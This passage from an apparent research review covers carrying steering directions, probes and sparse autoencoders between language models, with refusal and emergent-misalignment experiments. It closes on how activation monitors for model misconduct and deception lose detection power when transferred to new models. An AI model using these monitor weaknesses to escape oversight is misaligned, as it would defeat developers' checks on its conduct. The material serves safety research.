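| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts from the tool's domain | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
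| Control: random source direction, ordinary questions | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

Recovery can be strongly negative for correctness because the baseline is the model's accuracy when it picks the answer with the highest probability, rather than the accuracy of random guessing. In Gemma-2-9B, the native direction raised accuracy on ARC from 64% to 85%, so random guessing, at 25% accuracy, would have a recovery of (25 − 64)/(85 − 64), or −186%.

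Armstrong and colleagues got the 102% figure by measuring refusal at one steering strength per target. Over the whole range of strengths, the same translated directions recovered 95% of the native effect, so the 102% figure doesn't mean that translation improves a tool.

The extra prompts can determine whether a single transfer works. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-70B with the refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B and asked it to name three jobs in computer programming. When the map was fitted without the extra prompts, the direction had no effect and the model listed the jobs. With harmful and harmless instructions included, the model refused in the same words as when steered with its own refusal direction. On average, 16 instructions of each kind were enough for full recovery, and 97% of the 500 runs with that many recovered at least 80%.

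Once the map included such prompts, neither family nor size made much difference for refusal. Recovery was 102% both within and across families. The direction from Llama-3.2-1B recovered 101% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%. When the map included only ordinary questions, average recovery ranged from 12% in Qwen2.5-7B to 81% in Gemma-2-2B, depending on the target model.

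### Why a direction outside the data disappears

Armstrong and colleagues used *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty on large coefficients. Suppose that one source coordinate x corresponds exactly to one target coordinate y = ax, with both measured from their averages. The regression chooses the coefficient w that minimises

Σ(y − wx)² + λw²

where the sum runs over the prompts and λ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

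w = a · s/(s + λ), with s = Σx²

If x varies a lot across the prompts, s is much larger than λ, and w is close to the correct value a. If x never varies, s is zero. The data then contain no information about where that coordinate should go, so the penalty sets w to zero. In a stream with many coordinates, the same shrinkage occurs along each principal component of the source activations.

In a simple example, the source model has two coordinates, one for how informal a text is and one for how much it praises something. The sentiment direction is (3, 4), the average for favourable reviews minus the average for hostile ones. The target model uses the source's code rotated by a quarter turn, so the correct translation is (−4, 3). The researcher fits the map on ordinary questions, which vary in informality (s = 99) but contain no praise or complaint (s = 0). With λ = 1, the map keeps 99% of the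 first coordinate and none of the second, so the carried direction is (0, 2.97), which is 53 degrees from the correct one. Steering along it would make the target's text more informal but no more favourable.

The researcher now adds two favourable and two hostile reviews, whose second coordinates are 1.5 above and below the average. This raises s for that coordinate to 4 · 1.5² = 9, so the map keeps nine tenths of it. The carried direction becomes (−3.6, 2.97), less than 3 degrees from the correct one. The regression needed examples that differed in favourability, but it did not need labels marking which were favourable.

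The *coverage score* c is the length of the tool after this shrinkage divided by its length before. In the example it rises from 2.97/5, or 0.59, to 0.93. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the two models correspond linearly, apart from random noise, the angle θ between the expected carried tool and the expected native one satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²)

The factor κ depends on the pair of models. It is 1 if their codes differ by a rotation, and larger if the correspondence shrinks the tool more than it shrinks some other directions. Computing c requires no labels from the target model, so a researcher can check coverage before using the tool.

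The average scores rise with recovery in every column.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary questions | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary questions and prompts from the tool's domain | 0.995 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The score for ARC was low with ordinary questions, even though 600 of them came from ARC itself. The questions had no answers attached, whereas the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer. Prompts on the right topic are therefore not enough if they leave out the kind of text being evaluated.

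The range of domains used to fit a map between models also explains earlier reports that such maps fail outside the domain they were fitted on. Halfway through the models' layers, a map fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from the same domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine domains did about as well as the nine single-domain maps.

The theory explains the trend better than the size of the effects. For refusal, runs with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%. But the correctness direction recovered 77% on TruthfulQA at an average score of 0.64, so a threshold that works for one tool can fail for another. The bound is also loose. Recovery on ARC was 88% at its best average score of 0.83, where the bound allows an error of 34 degrees even if κ is 1, and any angle once κ exceeds 1.8.

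The score also doesn't help in choosing a source. Among maps fitted on ordinary questions, its correlation with refusal recovery across pairs was −0.05. Armstrong and colleagues did somewhat better by replacing the target's activations with translated source activations and measuring how much the target's predictions changed. Choosing the source that caused the smallest change raised average recovery from 54% to 67%, compared with 80% for the best choice in hindsight.

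### Whether coverage explains the less favourable reports

Results from other groups are more mixed. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) reported that steering vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour) worked after translation between models. According to Armstrong and colleagues, that study fitted its maps on each task's own data, in models of up to 3 billion parameters. The coverage account predicts success in that setting.

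The hardest case is an experiment in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Syed trained four small models from different families on insecure code, and the models then inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Subtracting the average activation difference between each fine-tuned model and its original reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Subtracting random directions of the same length changed at most two answers in the three models that passed all of Syed's controls.

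Syed then used ridge regression to translate these directions between models. In six of the twelve ordered pairs, the translated direction reduced the number of answers with code by between 13 and 46. But in all six, a random direction of the same length had at least half that effect, so Syed concluded that the translated directions were disrupting the target model in general.

Coverage explains part of this. Syed fitted the maps only on activations from before the fine-tuning, for 115 prompts. The misalignment direction is the change that fine-tuning made, so those earlier activations may not vary along it at all. They can span at most 115 directions in a stream more than a thousand numbers wide. The map may therefore have lost most of the misalignment direction, just as the map in the two-coordinate example lost praise.

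In the Qwen model, random directions as long as the native one changed at most two answers, while those as long as the direction translated from Gemma changed at least 22. The translated vectors were probably long enough for a push in any direction to disrupt the model, an effect that poor coverage does not explain. Armstrong and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every direction the same length, set to the lowest strength at which the native tool worked. Refitting Syed's maps with activations from the fine-tuned models included, and then steering with shorter vectors, would test the coverage explanation directly.

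Model size is another proposed explanation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, Agarwal's *Cross-Architecture Steering Transfer in Language Models* (2026) found that translated steering worked for most concepts in models above roughly 1.7 billion parameters and less well in smaller ones. In Armstrong and colleagues' own study, however, the two smallest target models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, recovered 97% and 102% of induced refusal when the map covered the domain. Agarwal's results also make it hard to measure how much of the steering effect survives translation, because native steering beat the baseline by only about two points. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) reports that the effect occurred at rates of 71.0% with translated directions, 68.0% with native ones and 65.7% at baseline, and that the advantage of translated directions was not statistically significant.

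Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested how well probes and steering directions transfer between three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using maps fitted only on Wikipedia text. For truthfulness and sentiment, translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probes' advantage over chance. Translated steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the native effect, a smaller share than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Gaps in coverage may account for some of the loss, because the maps predicted activations less well on the truthfulness and sentiment texts (R² of 0.13 to 0.47) than on neutral text (0.48 to 0.70). Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

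They also found that the best probe within a model was never the best steering direction. For truthfulness, steering with the probe changed the model's answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering with the difference between averages, at the same level of disruption to unrelated text. A researcher who carries a probe to a new model and steers with it can therefore lose much of the effect, apart from any loss caused by translation.

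The favourable results extend to larger target models. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that shortens the reasoning of a model with 1.7 billion parameters and mapped it into models with 8, 30 and 235 billion. The mapped direction shortened their output by 30% to 35%, while random directions mapped the same way lengthened it. The questions were too easy to show whether reasoning suffered, since the larger models already answered about 98% or more of them correctly.

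### Why a dictionary needs more than a map

A map between two models' activations can also transfer a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because an SAE reads and writes along directions. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with a smaller and a larger model from each of the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families. They trained two maps together, one from each model to the other, and added a penalty for failing to recover the original activation after applying both. Multiplying the weights of the smaller model's SAE by these maps gave an SAE for the larger model.

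The translated SAEs were better than random ones but clearly worse than native ones. In Gemma they left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. Chen and colleagues point out one cause that changing the prompts cannot remove. The residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia-70m and 768 in Pythia-160m, so every direction in the translated SAE lies within a 512-dimensional subspace of the larger stream. The coverage score would not detect this, because it measures what the map loses from the source, not what the target has in addition.

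An SAE dictionary is also harder to transfer than a single direction. A direction computed as a difference between averages only has to be mapped correctly on average, so errors on individual prompts largely cancel. An SAE has to reconstruct every activation, so those errors count in full. This would explain how a map with an R² near 0.5 can transfer a refusal direction almost perfectly and still be inadequate for a dictionary.

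The translated SAE was still a good starting point for training. For the Pythia pair, Chen and colleagues reached a high level of explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than from a random start, counting the computation used to fit the maps.

Single vectors transferred better in the same study. A probe trained on Pythia-70m was about as accurate on translated activations from Pythia-160m as a native probe trained on Pythia-160m. Steering vectors that change the language of a response, when transferred between the Gemma models, worked nearly as well as native ones for some languages and hardly at all for others.

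### Readable in both models, used in one

Armstrong and colleagues regard the transfer of refusal as evidence that the two models share a mechanism. The objection to stitching applies here too, since the map between the models may produce the transfer. If the source's activations clearly differ between harmful and harmless instructions, a regression fitted on such instructions learns to send each group's average close to the target's average for that group. The transferred direction then roughly matches the target's own, whether or not the source uses the difference between the groups.

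Armstrong and colleagues' results include a similar case. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful instructions, and adding its own refusal direction made it refuse at most 20% of harmless ones, so they excluded it as a target for refusal but kept it as a source. With all 512 instructions in the map, the lowest recovery in any of the 500 runs was 67%. Directions from Mistral, which barely work in Mistral itself, must therefore have recovered at least that much in every other model.

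The 102% figure is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the 54% from the map fitted to ordinary questions. That map was fitted without harmful instructions, so it could not learn the target's averages from them. Transferring a refusal direction also doesn't reduce the number of labeled examples needed, since building one directly in the target from 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions recovered 97%.

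The correctness direction depends more on the source model. When the map included answers from ARC, directions from every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters had an average recovery of 86% or more. The two smaller sources, whose own directions barely beat the baseline on ARC or fell below it, gave recoveries between −25% and 89%, depending on the target. Here the source supplies information about which answers are right that an unlabelled analysis of the target did not find. The strongest direction of variation in the target's own activations on the same unlabelled answers had a recovery of −14%. The carried direction was about as useful as 25 labelled questions.

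Even if a direction predicts correctness in two models, neither model may use it to choose its answers. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested this with 16 language models and 800 reasoning problems. Probes that predicted whether one model would answer correctly were right 66% of the time on other models. Removing the directions behind these predictions changed only 1.5% of the models' answers, or 5.5% in a repeat test on problems that most models solved.

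This experiment is less decisive than it looks, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. The probe improved on that by only three points, so it found little, and removing what it found should change little. The distinction still matters for Armstrong and colleagues, who never steered with their correctness and sentiment tools. Those tools show that the information is present in the target in a form a linear map can extract, which may be enough for a monitor. Explaining how the target reaches its answers would also require intervening on the target.

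Usama and Chang also infer that findings about how models process their input will transfer between models, but that findings about late reasoning circuits probably will not. They split each model at the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. However, untrained models had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, so the high early score need not reflect anything the models learned. A low CKA does not rule out a good linear map either, as the stretched network showed. Armstrong and colleagues successfully transferred correctness and sentiment at three quarters of the models' depth, although their maps became less accurate in later layers.

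### What each kind of finding needs

These results, together with those on seeds and circuits, suggest that findings further down the table generally need more work in each new model.

| Finding | What it needs in another model | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Existence claim, such as "chat models have a refusal direction" | A new search by the same method | The direction induced refusal well in 10 of the 11 models of Armstrong and colleagues |
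| Geometry, or which inputs lie close together | The same inputs in both models, and a baseline | Agreement on neighbours is better established than agreement on distances |
| Direction or probe | A map whose prompts cover the tool's domain | Close to native for refusal, correctness and sentiment |
| SAE dictionary | A map and further training | Cheaper than a fresh start in Pythia |
| Named neuron or head | A search for a counterpart with the same activity or effect | 1% to 5% of GPT-2's neurons have a close match in other seeds |
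| Full circuit | A new trace through the model | The steps often recur, but in different heads |

An existence claim is at the top because it carries over only the search method, not the numbers. A failed search can still mislead. In Qwen2.5-72B, the refusal direction induced no refusal at any strength a quarter or half of the way through the model, but complete refusal at three quarters. Halfway was the depth that worked in nine of the other ten models, so a researcher who looked only there would have concluded that the largest model had no such direction. Researchers therefore need to find both the layer and the direction again in each model.

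Findings about neurons and circuits are the hardest to transfer because their names refer to positions in one network. A linear map can translate a vector, but it can't be used to find which head in the other model performs the same function, and that function may be spread over several heads. Nobody has yet shown that maps between residual streams can transfer a circuit, and Armstrong and colleagues list both circuits and SAE features as untested.

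### Closed models and new generations

Fitting a map requires activations from the target model. A researcher outside the company that owns a closed model can see only its outputs, so they can't use anything listed below geometry in the table, and they can use geometry only if the company releases vectors for chosen inputs. For a closed model, a finding from a small or open model is therefore a prediction about what the developer would find by examining the model's internals. The prediction for refusal is fairly strong, since recovery showed no trend with size from 1 to 72 billion parameters. But all 11 models were open, and their developers trained them in broadly similar ways. The pattern could fail to hold in a model with a different architecture or a much longer course of reinforcement learning.

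A developer can carry a tool from its old model to its new one because it can run both. Such tools include monitors that read a model's activations for signs of misconduct. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic considers this monitoring increasingly urgent because newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor of the text to catch. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

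Using the old monitor unchanged is risky even when the two models are closely related. Base and chat models often share enough of their internal conventions for this to work, but *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, by Liu and Sreedhar, reports that a direction for cognitive biases controlled an instruction-tuned model but did not transfer cleanly to a related model trained to imitate a reasoning model. A map between the models can help with such changes. Between base and instruction-tuned models, Armstrong and colleagues recovered 93% to 101% for TruthfulQA and sentiment when the map covered the domain, and 61% to 92% for ARC.

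A monitor has to keep false alarms rare, so average recovery can overstate how well it works after being carried to another model. Suppose the native probe ranks a random bad case above a random harmless one 97% of the time, and scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread. With a threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases, the probe catches 63% of the bad ones. Sadeghi and Becker found that translated probes kept 65% to 79% of the distance between the two groups, measured in units of their spread. A probe that keeps 70% still ranks 91% of pairs correctly, but it catches only 32% of the bad cases at the same false alarm rate.

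Coverage is also harder for misconduct than for film reviews. Fitting the map requires prompts on which the old model's activations vary along the monitor's direction, which probably means examples of the misconduct itself. The new model also has to process the same text in a comparable way. If a prompt leads the old model to deceive and the new one to answer honestly, the regression pairs activations that represent different things. The coverage score would still be high, because it hardly depends on the new model. No map can supply a direction for a kind of misconduct that the old model never represented.

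A small labelled test on the new model would expose most of these failures, and it takes few labels to make the carried tool unnecessary. With ten film reviews, a carried sentiment probe was 9 points more accurate than one trained on the new model with labels, but with 25, the probe trained on labels was slightly more accurate. A carried monitor is therefore most useful to a developer in the first days of a new model, before anyone has collected enough examples of its misconduct to train a replacement.
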